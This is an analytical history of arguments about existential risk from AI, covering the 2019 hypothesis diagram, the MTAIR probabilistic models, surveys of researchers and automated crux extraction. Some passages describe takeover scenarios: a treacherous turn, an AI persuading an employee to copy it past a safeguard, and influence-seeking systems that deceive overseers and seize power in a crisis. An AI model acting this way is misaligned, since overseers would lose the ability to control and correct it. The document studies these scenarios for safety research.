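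Some researchers who took gradual misalignment seriously still expected people to deal with it. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from Longtermists*, an issue of Shah's newsletter, summarizes conversations with four optimists, including Shah and Christiano. They thought discontinuities were relatively unlikely and expected machine-learning researchers to try to fix safety problems as the evidence for them grew. But Shah admitted in his comment on Adamczewski that his optimism came mostly from a general faith that humanity can handle problems. He had no good specific account of why gradual misalignment would not happen, or of how people would fix it if it did.

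### Why the loss might be permanent

Even if people fail to correct misaligned AI for a while, they might recover later. In Bostrom's argument they can't, because a machine with a decisive strategic advantage has no rivals and can prevent anyone from reversing what it has done. Without the jump in AI capabilities, a separate argument is needed to show that the harm would be permanent. Adamczewski noted that Christiano and Grace seemed agnostic about whether the harms they described should count as existential risk.

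One possible answer is the prosaic argument in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. In this argument, by the time the damage is obvious, competition and the growing complexity of AI decisions have given AIs most of the wealth and influence that people would need to undo it. Christiano's two failure scenarios develop this idea.

Competition could keep everyone from fixing a problem they fully understand, but a treaty or a law might end the competition. A loss of understanding caused by complexity is harder to reverse, because people who can't evaluate an AI's decisions can't easily write a law against the bad ones. The case for a permanent loss is therefore much stronger if both happen, and considerably weaker if researchers find ways to oversee systems more capable than themselves.

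Christiano and Grace also have to show that a future shaped by misaligned AI would be both irreversible and worse than the ordinary change in values between generations. Few people call it a catastrophe that their ancestors would disapprove of them. Showing that the future would be worse would be easy if the AIs' aims had little to do with anything humans care about, but much harder if the AIs were only somewhat misaligned.

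### Fast progress without a jump

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates the question of whether progress is discontinuous from the question of how fast it is. Progress is discontinuous if capability, or its rate of growth, suddenly steps up as a new kind of growth begins. Continuous progress can still be extremely fast if a single trend keeps accelerating, though calling it "gradual" can suggest that it is slow.

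Suppose capability at time *t* is

*y* = 1 / (*T* − *t*),

where *T* is some fixed date. The curve has no step before *T*, but capability doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Sixteen years before *T*, the next doubling takes eight years. The one after that takes four years, then two, then one. A government that needs three years to investigate an accident and pass a law keeps up with the first two doublings and then falls behind for good. No real technology could follow this curve all the way, since it becomes infinite at *T*, but a trend could resemble it for long enough to matter.

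So trial and error might fail without any discontinuity. Adamczewski partly allows for this in the quoted passage, where he says that correction gets easier the slower the scenario is. But he still sorts arguments by whether they need a discontinuity, while correcting mistakes depends more on how much time people have compared with how much they need. A decisive strategic advantage depends instead on how far ahead the leader is, and fast progress could turn a lead of a few months into a large one.

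The post also disputes how much had changed, arguing that people had become less confident in a discontinuity but had kept most of the other premises. Christiano agreed with other safety researchers that progress would be very fast by the time AI reached human level, and disagreed with them mainly about how much the world would have changed before then. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also saw some drift in the arguments but said his basic concern had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and those with problematic objectives might have reason to disempower humans. Adamczewski's table is compatible with this, since Bostrom, Christiano and Grace all share the premise about misalignment.

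Other writers have since applied the same test to newer arguments. *Continuity Assumptions* identified 13 numbered items in a post by Yudkowsky in which discontinuity was the whole point or a significant part of the difficulty, but warned that "continuity does not imply safety". It also noted that progress that is sudden in calendar time may not be sudden relative to the amount of learning. For example, the leap from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, two programs that play Go, looks much smaller when plotted against training effort. This may not help people much, since they have to react in calendar time.

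The question came up again with Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reports that several reviewers complained that the book assumes lessons from earlier AI will not carry over to superintelligence, although Yudkowsky and Soares say alignment would fail even if progress were gradual. ("FOOM" is a nickname for explosive self-improvement.) The post's author had found only one explanation of why it would still fail, and thought that explanation made the same assumption.

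### Asking people for their actual reasons

Adamczewski wanted people who prioritize AI to say which arguments mattered to them. He said this would help people judge how strong the case was and choose what to work on, and would prevent serious misunderstandings with skeptics and sympathetic outsiders. For example, a skeptic might spend months refuting the discontinuity assumption and then learn that the person they were arguing with had been worried about war instead.

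He described three attitudes that someone concerned with the long-term future might take toward a discontinuity, and allowed that many people would fall between them:

- They think a jump is probable and prioritize AI for that reason. Its likelihood is a crux for them.
- They prioritize AI for reasons that do not involve a jump.
- They prioritize AI because a jump is possible, and would do so even if it were very unlikely, because they see no other plausible way to affect the long-term future.

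A commenter thought this list left out a position that seemed common among people who worry about a jump, which is that a jump is less than 50% likely but likely enough to prepare for. Suppose someone gives a jump a 10% chance and thinks it would lead to catastrophe 30% of the time, for a total risk of 3%. If they would switch to preventing pandemics once the risk from AI fell below 1%, they should switch when their estimate for the jump drops below about 3.3%. The likelihood of a jump is still a crux for this person, even though they don't expect one. Evidence that lowered their estimate from 10% to 5% would not change their priorities, and a skeptic could easily mistake this for stubbornness.

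Shah replied that the argument from large impacts still motivated him most, with gradual alignment failures as a particularly important case. His own work did not really address misuse or war.

The document got less discussion than Adamczewski had asked for. Ngo posted a link and a long summary on LessWrong with Adamczewski's permission, and Dai replied that he felt discouraged from commenting. He guessed that people had already discussed the document at length in private, so his comments might repeat what others had told Adamczewski. He thought some of its open questions had fairly obvious answers, but he could not tell whether nobody had suggested those answers or Adamczewski had heard them and found them unsatisfactory. Adamczewski also did not seem to be available to explain.

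Dai's complaint shows a problem with listing open questions about other people's arguments. A question is evidence against an argument if nobody can answer it, but not if the author has left out the answers, and readers of the document had trouble telling which was the case.

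## Cottier and Shah's diagram of hypotheses, August 2019, and the model built on it

Adamczewski wanted people to say which arguments had persuaded them. Three months after he posted his document, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), with a diagram meant to show why someone might accept one argument and not another. They largely agreed with the recent talks and posts that had begun to separate the arguments, but thought these had left the cruxes unclear.

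Looking for cruxes can make a disagreement more useful. Suppose one researcher wants to prove theorems about AI and another wants to experiment on current systems. They could argue about which work is better. But if they discover that one expects a single machine with goals of its own and the other expects a large collection of limited tools, they can argue about that instead, and each can say what evidence would change their mind.

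The method works less well for people who have several separate reasons to worry about AI. Someone with three such reasons, each sufficient by itself, will keep worrying if one fails, so none of the three is a crux, even though together they make up the whole case.

### Boxes and arrows

The diagram has boxes for hypotheses, for the arguments and scenarios that depend on them, and for approaches to research. Each hypothesis is a question, with arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" leading to other boxes. "Defer" is for readers who think nobody understands the question well enough to answer it yet. Some arrows have a short reason beside them, and Cottier and Shah warned readers not to follow an arrow blindly, since they might disagree with the reason.

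An arrow stands for a flow of evidence or a loose relation, not a logical implication, so certainty about one answer can fade over a long route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "yes" to one question makes a "yes" to the next 70% likely, a "no" makes it 30% likely, and the same is true of the following step. A reader who is certain of the first "yes" should then be only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% confident of a "yes" two steps later, compared with 42% after a first "no". If the arrows were strict implications, the reader would still be certain after any number of steps.

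Cottier and Shah described their selection criteria only in hindsight. An idea had to be closely connected to the problem of AI systems optimizing against humans, and someone had to have explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. They left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among safety researchers, including the orthogonality thesis and the complexity of human values. That is sensible in a diagram of disagreements within the field, but an outsider may well reject one of those premises. Garfinkel, who commented on drafts, had already doubted that the complexity of values mattered as much as people thought.

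### The fifteen hypotheses

The questions fall into five groups. The last column gives the scenario or kind of research that a "yes" makes more plausible.

| Group | Question | A "yes" supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Will the first AGI behave like a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent? | Fear of a superintelligence that resists correction |
| Agency | Do such agents have a worthwhile advantage over other very capable systems? | People building agents on purpose |
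| Agency | Do separate modules outperform one integrated system with the same resources? | AI as a collection of services |
| Agency | Will AI go on lacking broad abilities and persistent, long-term goals as AI research becomes automated? | AI as a collection of services |
| Agency | Will agents develop incidentally from something that people or AIs build? | Agents that nobody planned |
| Agency | Does a capable enough AI converge on the rational pursuit of goals? | Agents that nobody planned |
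| Agency | Will optimization processes produce powerful optimizers of their own? | Agents that nobody planned |
| Speed | Will capability jump on the way to AGI? | Little chance to correct course |
| Speed | Is an AI that improves itself more likely than automated research spread over many systems? | A jump after AGI |
| Speed | Will capability jump after AGI? | Little chance to correct course |
| Machine learning | Do current methods scale to AGI? | Safety research on current systems |
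| Machine learning | Does building aligned AI require a much deeper understanding of intelligence? | Foundational research |
| Corrigibility | Do corrigible AIs tend to become better aligned? | Correcting course by feedback |
| Failure | Will a catastrophic failure be overwhelmingly hard to recognize or anticipate? | Near proof-level assurance |
| Failure | Could gradual gains in AI's influence let small problems add up to a catastrophe? | Fear of a slow loss of control |

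Almost half the questions are about agency. Cottier and Shah defined AGI by what it can do, so an AGI need not be an agent. They used "goal-directed" to mean behavior that carries over to new circumstances and tends to acquire power and resources, and they admitted that nobody had formalized the idea.

People might build agents deliberately because agents are more efficient or easier to think about, or because they want to build something like a human. They might instead build Drexler's services if they decide that agents are too dangerous or too difficult. Whether services could compete with agents depends partly on the trade-off between specialization and coordination. Separate modules can each specialize, but they have to share information and may work against one another. Human workers specialize, which seems to favor modules, though they may do so only because their brains are small.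 The human mind looks fairly integrated, and so do machine-learning systems that learn a whole task from start to finish.

Agents could also appear by accident if training produces an optimizer, as natural selection did when it produced humans. Researchers call this mesa-optimization, and it causes the inner optimizer problem. Krueger gave the name "convergent rationality" to a more general version, in which any sufficiently capable system ends up pursuing goals rationally. Cottier and Shah thought this assumption was common and important but confused. It might be a theoretical property of capable systems or only reflect how people like to describe them.

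Among the hypotheses about speed, Cottier and Shah distinguished a jump in capability on the way to AGI from one after it, and credited the distinction partly to Garfinkel. The first would most likely come from a new algorithm, a new architecture or a large increase in resources, and the second from self-improvement. If the jump comes after AGI, people at least have some time to study a system of roughly human ability.

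The questions about machine learning matter most to someone choosing what to research. If current methods will not scale to AGI, much of the safety work on them may be irrelevant. Defenders of this work accept that, but argue that the chance of it being relevant is enough to justify doing it. Someone who believes the methods will scale could still prefer foundational research because they think alignment needs insights that building capable systems does not.

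The hypothesis about corrigibility draws on Christiano's idea that a corrigible AI tries to help its overseer, so it keeps improving its model of what the overseer wants and makes sure that any systems it builds are aligned too. Small errors therefore tend to shrink, and only a large error pushes the AI out of the "basin" where this happens. As an invented example, suppose each generation of AI halves the error it inherits and adds one new unit of error. Starting from 10, the error goes to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and settles near 2. If each generation instead increases the inherited error by half and adds one unit, the error goes to 16, 25 and 38.5, and keeps growing. The dispute is over which kind of process corrigibility is.

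### The route to near proof-level assurance

Someone who expects the first AGI to be a goal-directed agent can reach a very demanding standard of safety in four steps:

1. The first AGI is a single agent that pursues its goals without limit and acquires power to do so.
2. Such an agent becomes superintelligent and does not let people correct it. This is more plausible to a reader who doubts that corrigibility has a broad basin.
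3. Its failures are overwhelmingly hard to recognize or anticipate. It might make a treacherous turn, or behave well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones. It might also get around every safeguard. If its designers forbid it to copy itself to another computer, for example, it might persuade an employee to do the copying.
4. People therefore cannot rely on testing and repair, because the first failure they notice may be the last. They need something close to a proof that the AI is aligned before they run it.

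Cottier and Shah associated the claim about hidden failure mainly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They thought the claim depended heavily on whether AGI would be an agent, and they called agency a strong crux for the whole route.

A reader can leave the route at any of the first three steps. Someone who answers "no" about agency has no obvious reason to fear a machine that plots against its overseers, but must still consider whether people will build agents later or create them by accident. Someone who expects an agent but believes in a broad basin of corrigibility can hope that it will help people find its faults. Someone who expects an agent that resists correction might still think its early failures will be easy to see.

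Reaching the last step doesn't show that near-proof is possible. A person could accept every step and conclude that nobody should build the machine.

### The route to correcting course by feedback

The rival approach is to deploy systems, watch what goes wrong and fix it. There are two ways to arrive at it.

One chain of hypotheses in the diagram starts with AI services. A reader who thinks modules outperform integrated systems, and that AI will continue to lack persistent goals of its own, will expect a broad collection of services instead of one agent. People are more likely to notice failures when no agent has reason to hide them. Cottier and Shah wrote that if people can avoid building goal-directed AI, they are more likely to be able to relax their approach and use feedback loops.

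The other starts with gradual progress. A reader who answers "no" to both questions about jumps expects plenty of opportunity for trial and error, so researchers could test how corrigible their systems are and correct mistakes along the way. This reader might still expect agents, as long as they improve slowly enough. At the opposite extreme, some researchers think corrigibility needs a new mathematical theory of preferences before anyone can be confident in it, or before it can work at all.

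Both ways lead to the hypothesis about creeping failure, which is close to Christiano and Grace's worry about a gradual loss of control. Each time people use more AI, the economic benefits may outweigh the harm, until society relies on a complex system that drifts away from human values or suddenly collapses. Answering "yes" to this hypothesis means that feedback is available but people may not act on it. The technical hypotheses barely cover whether people would act.

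### What readers found missing

One reader noticed that every hypothesis concerned technical matters and accidents, and wanted Cottier and Shah to say more clearly that the diagram excluded misuse and structural risk. Cottier agreed that those risks deserved similar work. He had the impression that people had written too little about them to make progress in mapping the disagreements, though he said there was a fair amount he had not read. The reader suspected that people writing about AI risk were partly responsible for the neglect, because they often refer to existential risk from AI in general while describing only accidents.

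The same reader suggested that the diagram was missing a crux about whether AI developers will be cautious and competent by default. Shah thought they would correct safety problems instead of hacking around them, since extinction would be as bad for developers as for everyone else. The reader's impression was that many people at MIRI expected superficial patches, and others might object that an institution would bear only a small part of the harm of extinction. Cottier called this a real crux and said he would like the diagram expanded to include it. It is the diagram's most serious omission, because someone could give the optimistic answer to every technical question and still doubt that developers' habits and incentives would lead them to correct course by feedback.

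Another comment pointed out that the diagram does not explicitly include when AGI will arrive. A researcher who expects it soon might work on current machine learning even if they would prefer a proof, because a proof would take too long. Cottier replied that he and Shah had chosen the scope partly out of personal interest and had not intended the diagram as guidance on what to work on.

One reader also did not understand why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to the scenario in which AI outcompetes humans economically, and suggested pointing it at the target loading problem instead. After a few months, Cottier was no longer certain of the original reason. His best guess was that AIs that outcompete people are in some sense optimizing against them, and that goal-directedness makes this worse. He thought the link to target loading was too weak to include within the diagram's "clutter budget".

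In October 2021 another reader tried to rebuild the diagram in software that could handle probabilities, and found more gaps. There was no arrow from the hypothesis that machine learning scales to AGI to the hypothesis that many powerful AIs will exist. There was also none from AI services to correcting course through feedback, although better tools should presumably help people notice and fix mistakes. These complaints are hard to assess because a missing arrow might mean either that two ideas are unrelated or that there was no room to draw the line, and the difference matters a great deal once someone adds probabilities.

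### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, whose team included Cottier, tried to build a larger map of the hypotheses and cruxes in debates about catastrophic AI risk, and then to turn the map into software that could accept probabilities. David Manheim (2021) introduced a sequence of eight posts about the project in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. Sam Clarke, Cottier and five others published a summary report in June, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

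Each node in the model is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity, such as the future cost of computing. Related nodes form a module, a smaller model inside the main one. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second. The first doesn't necessarily cause the second, just as smoke is evidence of fire without causing it. The arrows never lead back to where they started, so a modeler representing a vicious circle has to spread it over successive points in time.

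The modules form a rough sequence:

- Some modules supply inputs: progress in hardware, AI research and neuroscience, the race to build advanced AI, and analogies with cases such as human evolution.
- Others use these inputs to estimate how and when AGI might arrive, whether its abilities would jump, and whether training would produce optimizers with their own goals.
- Further modules represent research on safety and whether it succeeds.
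- The final modules estimate two kinds of failure, which the team called "catastrophically misaligned" AI and "loss of control".

(The team wrote "high-level machine intelligence" for roughly what others call AGI.)

The first kind of failure requires one AI project or a coalition to gain a decisive strategic advantage and be misaligned. The AI can be misaligned only if it exists, nobody aligned it beforehand, and nobody can correct it afterward. Correction depends on whether the AI is corrigible and, if it is not, on how fast it improves and whether it hides its behavior. The team also counted a project as misaligned if its AI obeys but the people in charge would use their advantage to cause an existential catastrophe. The model therefore includes some of the misuse that the 2019 diagram left out.

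Nobody knows how large an advantage has to be to count as decisive. As an upper bound, the team considered a project that outgrows the rest of the world until it produces more than half of the world's output. To use invented figures, suppose a project starts with 1% of the world economy and the rest barely grows. It has to double between six and seven times to match the other 99%. That takes about seven months if it doubles every month, well within a one-year lead, but if it doubles every year, its rivals have more than six years to catch up. The team thought a much smaller advantage might be enough, since people have taken over countries by political manipulation without first owning most of the wealth.

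Loss of control covers catastrophes in which nobody gains a decisive advantage. In one version, AI systems acquire influence in many small steps, until people gradually lose control or a large automated system fails beyond repair. In another, the AIs do what people ask, but competition between people destroys most of what they value. The category therefore includes some structural risk.

The team acknowledged that the model treated the possible failures as more distinct than they are, and that it left out both recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which some AIs are aligned and others are not.

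### A three-node example

A very small network shows what the numbers add. All the figures in it are invented.

Let one node be whether the first AGI is a goal-directed agent, with a probability of 50%. Let another be whether its abilities jump, with a probability of 20%. Both have arrows to a third node, whether people fail to correct the AI in time. The third node needs a probability for each combination of answers:

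| Goal-directed agent? | Jump? | Chance that people fail to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| No | No | 5% |

The overall chance of failure weights each row by how likely it is:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18, or 18%.

People can also use the network to find a crux. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both accept the table. The optimist assigns a 20% probability to an agent and 10% to a jump, which makes the chance of failure 10%. The pessimist assigns 80% and 40%, which makes it about 31%. Adopting only the pessimist's view of agents would raise the optimist's estimate from 10% to 20.5%, while adopting only the pessimist's view of jumps would raise it to 16%, so the two should discuss agents first.

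The missing arrow between the agent and the jump now means that learning about one gives no information about the other. But goal-directed agents might be better at improving themselves. If a jump is 35% likely with an agent and 5% likely without one, its overall probability is still 20%, but the chance of failure rises from 18% to about 20%. The effect here is small, but a large model may leave out hundreds of such arrows.

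For large models, the MTAIR team planned to use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random answer for each node according to the probabilities and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that end in catastrophe is the estimated chance of catastrophe. The computer can also draw the probabilities from a range. In the example, if someone thinks the chance of a jump could be from 5% to 50%, the chance of failure ranges from about 14% to 26%.

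### How far the numbers got

In 2021 the work of estimating probabilities for the model was still mostly planned. Before asking experts for estimates, the team wanted to check whether they used terms the same way, since two people can give different dates for AGI just because they define it differently. It designed an exercise in which experts sort cards with technical terms into piles and explain their choices. Team members had tried this among themselves but not yet with outside experts. They also thought the map might prove more valuable than any estimates.

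Members of the project later published a working quantitative model in *A model based approach to AI existential risk*. It starts from Carlsmith's argument rather than putting numbers on the whole map. Carlsmith breaks the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises. The first is that people can build the relevant systems by a given date, and the last is that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six conditional probabilities gives the overall risk. Users can enter their own numbers and choose how much weight to give broader considerations, such as the second species argument.

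The model showed how much experts disagreed. One might answer 15% to a question and another 80%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had asked several researchers to review Carlsmith's argument and estimate each premise, and the median risk implied by their answers was 9.15%. The modelers also fitted a distribution to the answers on each premise. One of the resulting curves gave a 50% chance that an expert's estimate would be below 1%. The method of combining the reviews therefore seems to matter almost as much as the reviewers' beliefs.

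*A model based approach to AI existential risk* supports its case for modeling with the example of a dispute over old oil platforms off the California coast. After decades of deadlock, a model helped 20 of 22 organizations agree on one plan. This is encouraging, but engineers know much more about removing an oil platform than anyone knows about the kind of AI that Carlsmith describes, which nobody has seen.

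Participants in a workshop on the model found two problems with its premises that better estimates cannot fix. One premise is that misaligned AI would cause at least a trillion dollars of damage before it takes over, which doesn't fit a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. Another is that alignment is difficult. Even if it is, some careful developers might have aligned systems that help to contain misaligned ones, so people estimating the later premises have to average over very different scenarios.

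More recent work has focused on particular dangers. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, which it presents as a first attempt in the tradition of nuclear safety. On catastrophic risk in general, the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts still disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters.

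### Extracting the map automatically

In a 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Valentin Meyer used language models to automate much of the work of building these maps. His system, AMTAIR, first turns a written argument into an outline of causes and effects, which a person can check, and then adds probabilities to make a network like the one above. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer estimates that building an MTAIR model by hand takes 200 to 400 hours of expert time. He reports that AMTAIR extracted Carlsmith's argument in minutes.

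Speed is easier to demonstrate than accuracy. Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary, and in the *Discussion* chapter he proposes adversarial tests but reports no results from them. In his example of a likely error, a writer says that current methods might achieve alignment but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. The system might record the claims about alignment and incentives separately and miss the connection between them, which a map of hypotheses is meant to show with an arrow.

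The thesis itself shows why people need to check the results. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises and gives their combined probability as 5%, but the listed numbers multiply to about 6.4%. The chapter also states that MTAIR gathered estimates through structured interviews with experts, although in 2021 the team had not yet used its new methods on outsiders.

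Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to look for cruxes in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third combined the results. The system then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers and identified the claims on which they conflicted. A conflict counted as a "root" if settling some other conflict would not make it disappear.

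For existential risk, the roots had a different makeup from the arguments as a whole:

| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Expected share, from how often speakers made such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

One of the comparisons is between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the risks manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. These are close to the questions that separate Cottier and Shah's two routes. The system found them without starting from the 2019 diagram, which is decent evidence that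 the diagram captured a real division.

Two human reviewers examined 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they were checking the extraction, and sorting disagreements into roots and kinds requires more judgment. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of experts. Still, Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project of this type, with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger over the next century.

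Knowing where people disagreed produced little convergence over the months of collaboration, but it does help with choosing what to measure. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, McCaslin and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build small networks of forecasting questions about AI risk, and the resulting questions were nine times as informative as standard ones from forecasting platforms.

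Recent progress in AI has made several of the 2019 hypotheses testable. Researchers can now study how far current machine-learning methods scale, whether developers prefer integrated agents to separate services, and whether AI that helps with AI research speeds it up smoothly or in jumps. They can also test whether existing models accept correction or hide their failures, although good behavior in a weak system is limited evidence that a much stronger one would behave well.

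## How researchers weighed the scenarios and told them apart, 2020 to 2021

Cottier and Shah's diagram showed how people could reach different views, but not how many people held each one. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organizations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied. They published a short version of the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. By then several people had proposed alternatives to the classic case, mostly in blog posts that had received much less scrutiny than Bostrom's book. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to learn which scenarios researchers considered most likely, partly to show which deserved more work.

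The questionnaire asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

- Superintelligence: the classic case, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of world domination.
- Influence-seeking: training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
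- Measurement: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- War: humans fight a war that causes an existential catastrophe, and would not have caused one without developments in AI.
- Misuse: people deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, other than in a war of that kind.

A sixth option covered all other scenarios. The influence-seeking and measurement scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, which Christiano posted in March 2019.

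### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Christiano thought AI would probably not go wrong through a malicious machine that surprises its creators. He described two other problems that he considered the most important if people fail to align AI, though he did not claim that either was new.

The measurement problem arises because trial and error depends on quick, measurable results. A political campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but no quick test can show Bob whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure and goals they can't.

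Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 1,000 crimes a year and people report 60% of them. Preventing a tenth of the crimes would lower the number of reports from 600 to 540. Making reporting so unpleasant that people report only 40% of crimes would lower it to 400 without preventing any crime. An AI trained to reduce reported crime would choose the second policy.

For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures or forbid the worst abuses. Christiano expected this work to become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would need AI for it too, and would have to train that AI on something measurable. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and regulators. When investors tried to use their wealth for some purpose, their advisers would deceive them into thinking they had succeeded. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since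 many really would be getting richer, and any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The influence-seeking problem concerns what training selects for. Developers search through a huge number of possible AIs and keep the ones that perform well. An AI that wants influence has reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do. So its results may look the same as those of an AI that just wants to do its job.

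Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs. It might do so often, because influence is useful for many different goals and only a narrow range of goals would match the intended one. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. However, if its understanding of the goal is still imperfect when it reaches that level, a slightly stronger desire for influence could improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding would. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

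Getting rid of these AIs would be difficult. Giving more power to systems that seem honest rewards them for seeming honest. Detecting the ones that only seem honest requires knowing something they don't, and once AIs can outthink people, the detectors must also be AIs.

The catastrophe would probably come when society was already in trouble, for example during a war or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, the disruption would push others into conditions they were not trained for, and more of them would fail. At some point people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. The influence-seeking systems would then gain more by securing power in whatever came afterward than by cooperating with existing institutions. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

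He expected the two problems to interact and to be worse if progress was fast. With a fast enough takeoff, they might occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world. In the discussion of the post, he called fast takeoff and war aggravating factors. He wanted to describe failure under something like business as usual, so that people could separate doubts about those factors from doubts about whether there was any risk.

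### What the respondents answered

The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. So researchers gave the classic scenario about the same probability as four others that had received far less attention, and gave a higher probability to a mixture of possibilities that almost nobody had analyzed.

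The medians were similar, but not everyone considered the scenarios equally likely. Nearly all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points, nearly half of the roughly 28 points it would have been if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

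People were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for the kind of certainty people have about a fair die.

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, which may look like a mistake. But medians don't have to add up to 100% even if each person's answers do, as three imaginary researchers show:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Total |
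|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

A median isn't affected by how extreme the highest answers are, so it doesn't reflect the 80% that each researcher gives to a favorite scenario. The survey's means were higher than its medians because a mean includes the full size of those answers. The means were 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for the rest.

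This also explains why the separate medians for the superintelligence, influence-seeking and measurement scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, while the median of respondents' totals for the three was 50%. All three scenarios involve misaligned AI taking control of the future, so the typical respondent gave about half of their probability to that outcome and the rest to war, misuse and other scenarios.

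### Shares of a risk of unknown size

All these figures show how researchers divided the probability among scenarios, assuming a catastrophe had happened. They don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. If two researchers each give the superintelligence scenario a 20% share, but one thinks the total risk from AI is 1% and the other thinks it is 50%, their probabilities for that scenario are 0.2% and 10%.

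The organizers also asked about the total risk but left the answers out of the public summary. Scott Alexander's blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) reported them from the unpublished full paper. The median was about 10%, and answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents were also counting war, misuse and catastrophes that humanity survives, so the figure is too broad to support Alexander's conclusion that most people working on alignment give a probability of around 10% to human extinction from unaligned AI. Someone who gave the median answers, a 10% total with half of it on misaligned AI, would put the risk from misaligned AI at 5%.

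Another survey suggests that such totals are unstable. In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked about 117 people working on long-term AI issues how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* reports that 44 responded. Their median answer was 20%, twice the total in the other survey, although the question covered only one cause. Bensinger's wording may include milder losses, and the two groups of respondents differed. Shah thought the disagreement about scenarios was another reason not to take Bensinger's results too seriously.

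In the survey, 69% of respondents also said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. The organizers pointed out that people may have come to expect some other catastrophe first, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they lost faith in Bostrom's premises. For example, someone might once have given the scenario 6%. If they now think war or some other disaster would come first in half of those cases, their estimate falls to 3%, even if they are as confident as before about a fast takeoff.

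### How much the survey can show

Several respondents complained that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, and Christiano's description supports their complaint. He expected influence-seeking AIs to act during a crisis such as a war, and said the result might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary conflict. A respondent who imagined this could reasonably have counted it under either war or influence-seeking.

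In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (October 2021), Clarke described about ten trial runs in which testers completed the questionnaire while saying aloud what confused them. On one tester's advice, the survey team changed whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive, and the next tester suggested changing it back. Clarke thought the concepts were too vague for precise questions. Two people could give the same number without anyone noticing that they had interpreted the scenario differently.

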